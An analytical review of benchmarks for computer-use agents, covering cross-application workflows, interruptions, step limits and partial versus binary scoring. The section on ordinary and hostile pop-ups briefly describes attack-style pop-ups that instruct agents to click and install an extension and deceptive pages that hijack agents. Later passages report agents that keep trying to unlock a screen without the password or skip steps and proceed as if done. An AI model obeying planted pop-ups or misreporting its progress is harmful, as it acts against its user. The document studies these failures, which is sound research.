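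### Other reasons for the low scores

The step budgets are 15 at level 1, 25 at level 2 and 40 at level 3, only about 40% to 55% more than the minimum an expert needs on average. An agent that opens the wrong menu a few times may run out of steps. At level 3, Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs took 14 more steps on average than its successful ones. Since no run could exceed 40 steps, the successful runs averaged at most about 26, fewer than the 27.81 actions that level 3 tasks require on average. The agent must have succeeded mainly on the shorter tasks or combined several actions in one step.

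Tight step limits probably lowered scores at every level, but they can't explain the result for tasks of about equal length, because there the cross-application tasks were allowed 25 steps and the single-application tasks only 15.

Some of the other models' scores are hard to believe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the single-application tasks, either from screenshots or when it had the accessibility tree, and met only 7% of their checkpoints from screenshots. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had scored 43.9% on OSWorld a few months earlier. Li and colleagues attribute the result to a weakness in reading the screen. A fault in the harness seems at least as likely, for example in how it converted the model's coordinates into screen positions. A score of zero on the easiest level can't be used to measure how much harder cross-application tasks are, so the evidence from WindowsWorld comes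 mainly from the Gemini models.

Typing also caused trouble. The main results come from Chinese instructions, and many of the files have Chinese names. The harness simulates one key press at a time, and the Chinese input method in Windows can intercept the keys and change the text. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the instructions in English, with screenshots only, its level 3 success rose from 8.0% to 14.3%, while level 2 barely changed. Cross-application tasks often involve typing file names, email addresses and subject lines, so some failures that look like poor coordination may be typing problems.

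Many cross-application runs also fail before the agent has moved anything between applications. On levels 2 and 3, again with screenshots only, Gemini 3 Flash missed the first checkpoint in 23% of runs and first failed at the second in another 26%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 39% and 22%. In the logo task, the first two checkpoints concern opening and cropping the picture, and the email comes in only at the fourth, so an agent that can't open the picture fails the task on a single-application step.

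### Crossing between systems without windows

On WindowsWorld, an agent can fail to find the right window or to click in the right place. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) removes both steps by having agents operate simulated business systems through tool calls, such as looking up a customer or creating a calendar event. Most of its 1,150 tasks stay within one of seven domains: email, calendar, file storage, Microsoft Teams, customer service, human resources (HR) and IT support. Another group of tasks, called Hybrid, usually combines two of these domains.

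In one Hybrid task, the agent checks the customer-service system to see whether a product's warranty extends beyond 2025. If it does, the agent records that the company has contacted the customer and schedules a discussion in the sales calendar, using the product's name as the description. Database queries then check the final state of both systems, including whether the agent followed the company's rules. The success rates are averages over three runs.

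Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, completed 30.7% of the Hybrid tasks, which cross between systems. That was ten points below its 40.7% average across the seven single domains. But its single-domain scores varied much more, from 51.9% for email to 23.8% for IT support. Of the 16 model configurations that Malay and colleagues tested, 15 did better on Hybrid tasks than on IT support tasks, which each stay within one system.

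Company rules cause much of the difficulty in IT support, HR and customer service tasks. In one customer-service case, the agent found an outdated help article, republished it, linked it to the case and assigned the case to the right person, but failed because it did not change the case's status to "pending", which the rules required. When Malay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans written by people, its success rose from 21.6% to 56.5% in HR and from 17.6% to 33.3% in IT support. These gains came from better planning within a single system and are larger than the difference between Hybrid and single-domain tasks.

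The comparison has the same weakness as WindowsWorld's level results, because the Hybrid tasks are not matched to the others for length. Across the whole benchmark, the commercial models' average success rate fell from about 35% on 4-step tasks to below 20% on 16-step tasks. Hybrid tasks also involve more data, with about 40 database tables per task compared with about 25 for the others. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed every WindowsWorld task from screenshots but completed 28.1% of the Hybrid tasks through tools, so it could coordinate two systems when it didn't have to operate their windows.

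A comparison on phones also suggests that the interface matters. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that tap on the screen and agents that can only type commands to the phone. Nine of its task templates combine information from several apps, such as "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?" None of the screen-based agents succeeded on more than 11% of these, and every command-line agent did better. A command-line agent can query the calendar and the messages directly and compare the times, whereas a screen-based agent has to open each app, scroll and remember what it saw. The comparison favours the command line, because Gu and colleagues chose tasks that touchscreens handle poorly and the screen-based agents used smaller models. It still shows that a task can be much easier for an agent that doesn't have to switch between screens.

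### Newer agents on workflows between a computer and a phone

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested models released about a year after those in WindowsWorld. The benchmark has 48 tasks on each of six platforms (Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web) and 12 workflows that use a desktop computer and an Android phone together. The phone appears in a window on the desktop. The agent edits or creates a file on the phone, moves it to the computer and uses it to make a document in LibreOffice. It then sends results back to the phone as notes, to-do items or calendar entries. The grader inspects both devices and fails any run in which the agent types phone-control commands instead of using the interface.

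The table compares results on the combined workflows with those on the three platforms that they involve.

| | Windows | Linux | Android | Computer and phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.4% | 74.6% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.5% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58.3% | 95.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human success rate on the combined workflows. It did about as well on them as on the Linux and Android tasks, and better than on the Windows tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse on the combined workflows than on any of the three platforms alone. If anything, people found the combined workflows slightly easier than the other tasks, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the two models' lower scores.

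With only 12 workflows, each is worth 8.3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10, GPT-6 Astra 7 and Gemini 4 Argon 6. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 98% for 10 out of 12, and about 28% to 85% for 7 out of 12. The results show that a leading agent can complete most of a set of long workflows across two devices, but not that Claude Opus 5.5 is better at this than GPT-6 Astra, or that crossing between devices doesn't reduce its performance.

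The agents also had 300 to 650 steps per workflow, compared with 25 or 40 in WindowsWorld. With that many steps, an agent can go back to a file to check a figure, or notice that a transfer has failed and repeat it. Some of the difference in results between the two benchmarks may therefore come from the step limits, although the models have clearly improved too.

OS-Omni classifies 53 of its 300 tasks as cross-application workflows. Shen and colleagues describe these as harder than single-application tasks, based on reading through the agents' runs, but they don't report a separate success rate for them.

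### Why crossing between applications might cause failures

From those runs, Shen and colleagues identify three things an agent must do in cross-application tasks: keep information when it switches windows, work out which application each part of the task belongs to, and update every destination before it stops.

An agent can lose information because it sees only part of its own history. In OS-Omni, agents received the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. An agent that reads a total in a spreadsheet, then opens a phone app and finds the right form, may no longer be able to see the total. It has to write the figure down somewhere, keep repeating it in its notes, or go back to the spreadsheet. The harness sets this limit, so a longer history might reduce the problem without any change to the model.

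*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of memory with 128 phone tasks that each use one to four apps. Two of the agents tested, Agent-S2 and M3A, completed 50.0% and 46.4% of the one-app tasks, but only 10.0% and 30.0% of the four-app tasks. There were only ten four-app tasks, so Agent-S2 completed one and M3A completed three. Removing agents' short-term memory reduced the benchmark's measure of retained information to zero, so agents evidently need that memory. But forgetting does not seem to explain all of the failures, because M3A retained slightly more information in four-app tasks than in one-app tasks (37.5% against 31.7%) and still completed a smaller share of them.

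An agent can also keep the right information when it tries to switch applications but put it in the wrong place. In one WindowsWorld run, the agent copied data from Excel to paste into Word. The switch to Word failed, and because the agent did not check which window was active, it pasted the data back into the spreadsheet.

Agents' confusion about where part of a task belongs is easiest to see when the task involves several devices. *JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents instructions that covered an Android phone, a Windows computer and a Linux computer. The agents sometimes failed to work out that "C drive" meant the Windows machine, or that "back to the computer" meant the one they had used before. Following three screens at once also made their clicks less accurate.

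JarvisGUI helps separate the effect of switching devices from the effect of dependence between steps, where a later step needs the result of an earlier one. It has 50 tasks of each of three kinds: dependent steps on one device, independent steps on several devices, and dependent steps on several devices. Averaged over the six models that Chen and colleagues tested, agents completed 26% of the subtasks when dependent steps stayed on one device, 27% when independent steps were spread over several, and only 9% when dependent steps were spread over several. Switching devices did not by itself lower the success rate on subtasks, but having to take something from one device and use it on another did.

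These were fairly small open models, and the best completed only 8% of whole tasks. The dependent tasks on several devices are also longer because they include extra steps for transferring files. Length clearly matters on this benchmark, since whole-task success on single-device chains fell almost to zero at four or more subtasks. Chen and colleagues found that agents often skipped a step, such as transferring or renaming a file, and then carried on as if they had done it.

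Agents also skip steps, which leaves some applications without the updates they need. An agent might put the right figures in a document but never create the calendar event or send the follow-up message. OS-Omni reports many runs that looked successful on the screen but failed the final check for this reason. However, the same thing happens within single applications. In OS-Omni's travel-booking app, an agent made five confirmed bookings, as many as the task required, but one was a duplicate and a required booking was missing. The agent that failed to mark a customer-service case as pending made a similar mistake within a single system.

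This kind of failure probably depends more on how many things the agent has to change than on how many applications they are in. Cross-application tasks usually require more changes, so part of their apparent difficulty may come from their length. Researchers could separate the effects of length and application count with paired tasks. For example, an agent could write the same Word report from the same figures, stored in an Excel file in one version and in a second Word document in the other. None of these benchmarks compares such pairs.

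## Experiments that add pop-ups and other interruptions

Researchers can test the effect of an interruption by running the same task with and without a pop-up, a comparison that is harder to make for cross-application work. In the experiments so far, nearly every agent completes fewer tasks when something interrupts it. The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly 80% of an agent's usual success rate, and it depends heavily on how the researchers design the interruption. None of the studies measured how often interruptions happen in real offices, so they don't show how much interruptions lower success at work.

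### The paired design and its measures

In these experiments, researchers run each task on an undisturbed ("clean") computer and again with an interruption. The correct result stays the same, which rules out messages that change the task itself. If c is the clean success rate and i is the interrupted success rate, then:

absolute drop = c − i

relative drop = (c − i) / c

An agent's absolute drop is the number of percentage points it loses, and its relative drop is the share of its clean success rate that it loses. The two can rank agents differently. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent programs running on GPT-5.5, Self-Operating Computer and WebVoyager. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, an absolute drop of 14.2 points and a relative drop of 16.6% (14.2 / 85.6). WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%, a slightly smaller absolute drop of 13.4 points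 but a much larger relative drop of 42.8% (13.4 / 31.3), because its clean success rate was so much lower.

The absolute drop is the number of additional tasks in a hundred that will fail. The relative drop is better for comparing how well agents cope, but it becomes unreliable when the clean score is very low, because failing just a few more tasks can then produce a large percentage drop.

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a third measure for its Android tasks, the robust success rate. This is the share of tasks an agent completed without an interruption that it also completes when interrupted. The rate was 73.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so interruptions seem to have made it fail about a quarter of the tasks it had completed without them.

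The effect looks milder in the underlying counts. The published percentages correspond to Gemini completing 122 of 152 tasks without interruptions and 104 with them, including 90 that it completed both times. It therefore lost 32 tasks but gained 14. A low-battery warning is unlikely to make a task easier, so most of the gains probably come from ordinary variation between runs, and some of the losses must too. Separating that variation from the effect of the interruptions would require a second clean run, to see how many tasks the agent completes again. GPT-4o lost 35 tasks and gained 22, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

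Repeated attempts can make interruptions look less harmful. Wu and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as completed if any attempt succeeded, so an interruption lowered the score only if all three attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, Self-Operating Computer's scores would imply single-attempt success rates of 47.6% without interruptions and 34.1% with them, a relative drop of 28% instead of 16.6%. This is only an illustration because real tasks vary in difficulty, but single-attempt success matters because people usually hope an agent will complete a task the first time.

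### How researchers create the interruptions

Of these experiments, OSWorld-Noisy most closely resembles an agent sharing a computer with a colleague. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, wrote 153 small programs, or generators, that each produce a brief event on the desktop during an OSWorld task. Forty-five imitate a second person who writes notes, types commands or browses folders in other programs. Another 99 produce notifications, update dialogs and similar background events, and nine push, shrink or partly cover the window the agent needs.

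The generators never type or click in a window they did not open, and they never touch files that the grader checks. The agent can always recover within a few actions, so every solvable task stays solvable. In the test, each task contains one event from one of 24 generators that the researchers kept out of training, and every agent gets the same event at the same moment.

The test uses 300 OSWorld tasks. Zhou and colleagues removed 13 whose grading was unreliable after a reset and 55 that needed special access to websites. Of the 68 removed tasks, 29 were cross-application, so the test has even less of that kind of work than OSWorld.

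*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine changes to each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, for 3,321 combinations. Five mainly affect what the agent sees: a pop-up, a different screen resolution, marks on the screen, subtitles, and an extra program whose windows overlap the others. Two more, a stray click on a button and a command that minimises every window, happen while the agent is working. The last two, a blocked internet connection and a locked screen, are in place before the agent starts.

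RealGUINoise has 207 tasks, of which 172 use saved copies of web pages from sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC, and 35 use five open-source Android apps. The researchers rewrote the pages and apps to add 42 types of "noise", meaning anything that disturbs the agent. Visual noise changes how the interface looks or covers part of it. Temporal noise delays information or interrupts the task, behavioural noise changes how controls respond, and logical noise makes content ambiguous or misleading. Some types, such as small text or regional dialect, are lasting features of a page, so the overall drop in performance on the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of interruptions alone.

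D-GARA has 152 tasks in eight Android apps for shopping, social media, video, maps and travel. Its software reads the text on the phone's screen and triggers an interruption when certain words appear. On a map app's main page, for example, it can show a request for permission to use the phone's location. Accepting opens the settings page, and refusing closes the app. Either way, the agent then has to find its way back.

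### How far success falls

The table shows results from all four experiments. Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, partly because RealGUINoise allows three attempts and OSWorld-Noisy allows eight.

| Benchmark | Agent | Clean | Interrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGUINoise, web | Self-Operating Computer | 85.6% | 71.4% | 17% |
| RealGUINoise, web | WebVoyager | 31.3% | 17.9% | 43% |
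| RealGUINoise, phone | Mobile-Agent-E | 40.0% | 25.7% | 36% |
| RealGUINoise, phone | AppAgent | 40.0% | 8.6% | 79% |
| D-GARA | GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 12% |
| D-GARA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 15% |
| D-GARA | UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 22% |
| D-GARA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 33% |
| D-GARA | AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 55% |
| OSWorld-Noisy | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.7% | 20.3% | 10% |
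| AgentHijack, pop-ups | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 58% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison in the table because they show the same model, a small one trained to operate graphical interfaces, on largely the same OSWorld tasks. In OSWorld-Noisy, the number of tasks it completed fell from 68 to 61. In AgentHijack, it completed fewer than half as many tasks when a pop-up appeared.

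Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since eight tries give an agent more chances to get past one notification. The design of the pop-up probably matters more. OSWorld-Noisy opens real windows that an agent can close or ignore. AgentHijack draws its pop-up onto the screenshot, by default over a quarter of the screen, and leaves the desktop underneath unchanged, so there is no window to close. Its published procedure has a setting for when stray clicks occur but none for when the pop-up appears, so the pop-up apparently stays on every screenshot, even after the agent clicks "OK". That click may also land on something behind the pop-up.

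UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed an average of 18.1% of the AgentHijack tasks across all nine changes, a relative drop of 25% from its clean score. (The paper's own average of 18.7% includes the clean score.) The general-purpose models had such low clean scores that their drops mean little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 4.2% of the clean tasks (about 16) and 1.4% of the tasks with a pop-up (about five), so its relative drop of 67% reflects a difference of about ten tasks. The paper gives the limit on steps per task as both 10 and 15, and either limit may help explain the low scores.

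### Which interruptions cost most

In RealGUINoise, temporal noise reduced agents' success rate the most, with a relative drop of 35.3%, compared with 26.7% for logical noise, 23.1% for behavioural noise and 16.0% for visual noise. Agents did almost as well on greyed-out or blurred pages as on clean ones. They failed every phone task interrupted by incoming calls or notifications at the top of the screen, but this result comes from very few tasks. The 35 phone tasks cover seven kinds of noise, which is five tasks per kind if the researchers divided them evenly, and each phone agent completed only 40% of its tasks even without noise.

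A pop-up can disrupt an agent even when it doesn't cover anything the agent needs. Sun and colleagues saw UI-TARS-1.5-7B click on a pop-up even though the button for its task was fully visible. When they changed the resolution, the model's success rate also fell, from 24.2% to 11.7%, because its clicks landed in the wrong places. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the experiment, which resized the screenshot but not the real desktop. An agent that read a button's position correctly from the smaller image would still miss the button unless the harness converted the coordinates.

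Losing focus reduced success less. Minimising every window lowered the same model's success to 20.8%, and the extra program with overlapping windows lowered it to 19.3%. In one run, the agent assumed its own last action had closed the window. In another, a stray click opened a menu while the agent was creating a file, and the agent switched to the menu and tried to save a file that did not exist yet. Stray clicks lowered overall success only to 22.5%, so the model usually recovered from them or they did nothing important.

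Agents also act on outdated information. After a D-GARA interruption crashed an app, GPT-4o reopened it and returned to the search page. Its record of earlier actions included typing the search term, so it pressed the search button without noticing that the box now contained a suggestion from the app. The task later failed, although the agent had dealt with the crash.

The problem may be more general than crashes. Pillai and colleagues gave models three screenshots from a desktop recording and asked them to put the screenshots in order. The best model got all three right 65.1% of the time. The test shows that models often misjudge what has changed between two screens, though it doesn't compare interrupted tasks with clean ones. An agent has to make the same kind of judgment when it looks at a screenshot taken just before a window opened.

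A dialog disrupts an agent much more if the agent can't close it and has to take a detour from its task. In D-GARA, when a dialog had an ordinary way out, such as "Close" next to "Install Now", Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96% of the tasks it could do without interruptions. The figure fell to 41% when "Install Now" was the only button and the agent had to go through the installation before returning to its task. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained for phone screens, fell from 82% to 9%. At work, an employee can usually close an update notice but has to deal with an expired login before continuing.

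In the cases the studies describe, agents seldom gave up and more often kept going until they ran out of steps. On a shopping site in RealGUINoise, an agent followed a misleading banner to the wrong page, tried to find the product in the page's source code, and returned to the normal search too late to finish within its ten-step limit. In a pilot study, people finished every task within that limit, but some of the agents' failed runs might have succeeded with more steps.

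AgentHijack's locked screen caused the most persistent behaviour of this kind. The agent kept trying to unlock it without the password, and its success rate fell to 10.5%. A sensible employee would ask for the password or report the problem. The experiment therefore usefully tests whether agents recognise that they are stuck, but it isn't a fair test of whether they can finish the work. The remaining successes may include OSWorld's impossible tasks, where an agent earns credit by giving up.

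### Ordinary and hostile pop-ups

Update notices and cookie banners interrupt everyone and aren't aimed at any particular agent. Attackers can also plant pop-ups with instructions meant to make an agent do something its user did not ask for, and whether agents obey them is a security question.

Some of the experiments blur this distinction. AgentHijack's pop-up follows a template from research on attacks. It displays screen coordinates and a message to click there to install an extension. A person would find this strange, but to an agent that works with coordinates it looks like a direct instruction. The 58% drop is therefore poor evidence of how ordinary pop-ups, such as chat notifications, affect agents, even though Sun and colleagues present the pop-up as one of several common disturbances.

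RealGUINoise also mixes ordinary interruptions with deceptive ones. Wu and colleagues describe its noise as non-adversarial, but it includes fake search bars and deceptive video thumbnails, some of which lead to a page that reads "You are hijacked!" Claude Computer Use, running on Claude Opus 4.8, avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of noisy ones. Reaching the hijacked page can count as unsafe, so part of that drop reflects how easily the agent is deceived rather than how it handles ordinary interruptions. OSWorld-Noisy and D-GARA are better tests of ordinary interruptions, and they report fairly small drops of 10% to 15% for the larger general-purpose models and for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

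### Whether stronger models cope better

D-GARA offers the best comparison of models. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B each completed 105 of the 152 clean tasks, but with interruptions GPT-4o completed 92 and Qwen only 70. The clean scores therefore did not show how well each model recovers. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models plan better, which would help an agent return to its goal after a detour. That seems plausible, although the two models also differ in many other ways. UI-TARS-1.5-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B were trained specifically for graphical interfaces, yet both lost a larger share of their successes than GPT-4o or Gemini did.

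However, a higher score on clean tasks does not guarantee a smaller drop when a pop-up appears. In AgentHijack, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored higher than the older UI-TARS-7B-DPO on clean tasks (24.2% against 16.2%) but lower with a pop-up on the screen (10.3% against 13.1%).

The agent program can matter as much as the model. In RealGUINoise, six of the seven agent programs used GPT-5.5, yet their relative drops ranged from 14% for OpenManus to 79% for AppAgent. The two phone agents, AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E, had identical clean scores, but Mobile-Agent-E kept three times as many of its successes. It has separate stages for planning, checking the result of each action and taking notes, which may have helped it recover.

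How an agent picks its targets may also affect how much visual noise harms its performance. The three programs that click on screen coordinates lost between 7% and 13% of their success to the noise, while the three that first choose an element from a list of those on the page or screen lost between 20% and 63%. A cookie banner might disrupt the list more than the picture. But with only seven programs that differ in several respects, Wu and colleagues rightly treat this pattern as exploratory.

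None of these experiments included the models that did well on OS-Omni's computer-and-phone workflows, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the pattern in D-GARA holds, interruptions should hurt the leading agents of late 2026 less than the table suggests, but nobody has confirmed this by running those agents on the same tasks with and without ordinary interruptions.

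### Training with interruptions

Training an agent on interrupted tasks can shrink the drop in performance that interruptions cause without making the agent much better. Zhou and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with two methods, once on clean tasks and once on noisy ones. Their own method, ENVS, searches for successful runs and trains the model to imitate them. The other, an existing method called ARPO, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

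| Training | Clean OSWorld | OSWorld-Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ENVS, clean tasks | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, noisy tasks | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| ARPO, clean tasks | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, noisy tasks | 22.3% | 21.7% |

With ENVS, noisy training removed the drop in success caused by interruptions. But the agent completed only two more interrupted tasks than the one trained on clean tasks, 87 instead of 85 out of 300, and four fewer clean ones. With ARPO, noisy training reduced the drop from 3.0 points to 0.6, but the agent did worse both with and without interruptions. A smaller drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. The biggest gain under interruptions came from learning to do the tasks themselves, since clean ENVS training raised success on OSWorld-Noisy from 20.3% to 28.3%.

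*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports more encouraging results for agents that call tools instead of clicking. Training with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool responses improved their scores both with and without such noise. How researchers add the noise seems to matter. In one comparison, agents scored 16.00 after training without noise and 21.50 with the full method, but only 13.25 when the noise was not controlled. Zhou and colleagues likewise gave their agents little or no noise on tasks that the model could rarely solve, but this was not enough to make ARPO work.

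Sun and colleagues combined training on altered screens with an "onlooker", a second copy of the model that describes each change on the screen and checks for problems before the agent starts. Together, these raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate with pop-ups from 10.3% to 21.5%. Its success rate without pop-ups also rose, from 24.2% to 27.8%, so the agent was better overall as well as less easily distracted.

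This gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers took 128 training tasks from the benchmark they tested on. Success on locked screens rose from 10.5% to 20.2%, but when the onlooker detected the lock, it requested that the computer be set up again, and the agent then worked on the repaired machine. This design is sensible for an office, where someone can unlock the screen, but the improvement does not show that the agent overcame the obstacle. On screens with a changed resolution, success rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%.

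### Mistakes in the request

Disturbance can also come from the user. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web, run code and read files. In some of the search tasks, the user misremembers a detail, for example when describing a Japanese cartoon seen long ago. The researchers compared these requests with versions that left out the false details. The errors lowered GPT-5's success rate from 48.15% to 40.74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 27.78% to 25.00%, relative drops of 15% and 10%.

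The percentages are consistent with 36 tasks run three times each. If so, GPT-5's successes fell from 52 of 108 runs without the errors to 44 with them, and Gemini's fell from 30 to 27, so Gemini's drop could easily be chance. The false details are also in the instruction from the start, unlike a pop-up that arrives midway.

Xi and colleagues also tested hiding information in files and making agents find their own tools. Hiding information had the largest effect on both models, and lowered GPT-5's success from 61.67% to 49.60%. But these two figures can't come from the same number of runs. The 49.60% matches 125 tasks run three times each, and no whole number of successes in 375 runs gives 61.67%. The comparison apparently mixes different sets of tasks, so some of the drop may come from the tasks themselves. Only the experiment with false details appears to compare the same tasks with and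 without the change.

### How often interruptions happen

All four interruption benchmarks are presented as representing common conditions, but none of their frequencies comes from a count in real offices. Chen and colleagues made network problems 42.8% of D-GARA's interruptions, and battery and overheating warnings another 28.3%, to reflect everyday phone use, but they cite no data for these proportions. Zhou and colleagues put exactly one event in every task, and Sun and colleagues applied every change to every task. These choices are reasonable for measuring the effect of an interruption, but they don't show how much interruptions contribute to the realism gap.

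The simplest correction is to multiply the absolute drop by the share of tasks that get interrupted. If that share is f, overall success is c − f(c − i), where c is the success rate without interruptions and i is the rate with them. Self-Operating Computer would lose 14.2 points if every task were interrupted, 7.1 if half were, and 1.4 if a tenth were. If only a tenth were, interruptions would affect the score less than grader errors do in many benchmarks.

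Longer tasks leave more time for interruptions. Suppose that interruptions arrive at random, r times an hour on average, that a task takes t hours, and that each interruption reduces the agent's remaining chance of success by a fraction d. The agent's success rate is then its uninterrupted rate multiplied by e^(−rtd). The following figures use Self-Operating Computer's relative drop of 16.6% for d and invented rates for r.

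| Length of task | One interruption an hour | Four interruptions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 112 seconds (the median for a person on OSWorld) | 99% | 98% |
| One hour | 85% | 51% |

Even four interruptions an hour would hardly matter on short tasks, but the same rate would halve the agent's success on an hour's work. The experiments are compatible with both results because they did not measure how often interruptions occur. They used only short tasks, with limits of 10 to 15 steps in three of the four benchmarks, although OSWorld 2.0 includes a much longer task with a moving pop-up.

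The formula is crude. It treats every interruption as equally harmful, though an agent that has closed one cookie banner will probably manage the next. An agent may also finish an hour of human work in a few minutes, which leaves less time for interruptions. The interruption rate also depends on where the agent works. An agent on its own virtual machine with notifications switched off has no incoming calls and no colleague moving its windows, but it would still encounter expired logins, cookie banners and slow pages. If companies run most agents this way, those are the interruptions worth counting, and the forced detours in D-GARA are a better guide to them than the notifications in OSWorld-Noisy.

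## Long workflows across several applications

OSWorld 2.0 replaces the original benchmark's few-minute tasks with workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. When XLANG released it in June 2026, the best agent completed about a fifth of the tasks, although it met more than half of the checkpoints. The best reported completion rates have since passed 40%, but on versions of the benchmark that are not strictly comparable. Agents clearly do worse on these workflows than on OSWorld's short tasks. But the length, grading, software and number of applications all changed at once, and the results give little evidence that working across applications is the main cause.

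### What OSWorld 2.0 adds

*OSWorld 2.0* describes a benchmark of 108 tasks and estimates that 69.6% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. Two annotators timed each task and gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, so the durations are approximate. The tasks include claiming expenses, applying for visas, editing video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing.

XLANG also hosts 31 websites for the tasks. Many imitate services such as Gmail, Slack and online banking under invented names like MailHub, TeamChat and VaultBank, so that an agent doesn't go to the real Gmail. Before a task starts, the harness fills the sites with messages, transactions and earlier submissions. Annotators made the names, dates and amounts consistent across all the sites. After the task, the grader reads the sites' data directly.

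While the agent works, the harness can deliver an email or chat message that changes the task, such as one that raises a budget limit. Unlike the pop-ups in the interruption experiments, such a message changes which result is correct. The agent can also ask a simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from a short set of facts about the task. In a trial, people judged all of its replies reasonable.

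Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which the grader applies to the final state, so the agent can work in any order. Programs check most of them. A language model is used for others, such as whether an email suits its context, and these account for 11.5% of the total score.

The most lifelike features appear in few tasks. New messages arrive in ten tasks, the screen keeps moving in six, and the agent needs to ask the user something in six. The expense claim described below includes both a new message and a need to ask the user something, so at most 21 tasks have any of the three features. An agent that could handle none of these features could still complete about 80% of the benchmark.

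### An expense claim from start to finish

In this task, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and accommodation reimbursed through a portal called ExpenseFlow. The instruction includes where to look but none of the figures. *OSWorld 2.0* documents one run, which used 493 of the 500 steps allowed.

The agent starts with the reimbursement policy open in LibreOffice Writer and the inbox, the bank and ExpenseFlow open in browser tabs. By step 9, it has scrolled to the account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It needs these codes for a form it opens at about step 290, so it has to remember them or look them up again.

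Step 10 moves to the inbox, which holds messages about the registration, two flight itineraries and two Airbnb stays. The receipts are real or close copies, and they contain more numbers than the claim needs. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $461.50 a night, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99.

The form also requires an employee number and a cost centre, which are not in the instruction or any email. At step 139, the agent finds them in an expense report that the user submitted earlier. At step 249, it filters the bank account for travel and finds four charges, two for flights and two for Airbnb, to match against the receipts. It then writes a short Python program that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. Finally, it opens the form, fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits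 the claim at step 492.

The run earned a partial score of 0.76. The agent entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Under binary scoring, the run counts as a failure. That is strict but not unreasonable, since a finance office would probably send the claim back.

In XLANG's description of the task, a new email also changes the claim while the agent is working, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. The published steps show neither complication, so readers can't tell from them whether the agent read the email or asked the user about the inconsistency.

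### How half the checkpoints become a fifth of the tasks

An agent's partial score can be much higher than its binary completion rate because it includes credit for unfinished tasks. For example, an agent that scores 1.00, 0.76, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.13 on five tasks has an average partial score of 54.8%, but it has completed only one of the five, or 20%. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent at launch, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary completion rate of 20.6%.

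If b is binary completion and P is the partial score, the average score on the tasks that an agent did not complete is (P − b) / (1 − b). The last column of this table applies the formula to the launch results in *OSWorld 2.0*. "Batched" means that the agent could take several actions per step.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Average on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
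| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 and the batched version of Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same partial score. Opus 4.7 finished about six more tasks, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it did not finish. Binary completion is the more useful measure for an employer who can use only finished work. A partial score is more useful if someone will check and repair the result, although it doesn't show how long the repair would take. Fixing one wrong location in an expense claim takes a minute, whereas a bracket with the wrong geometry may have to be modelled again.

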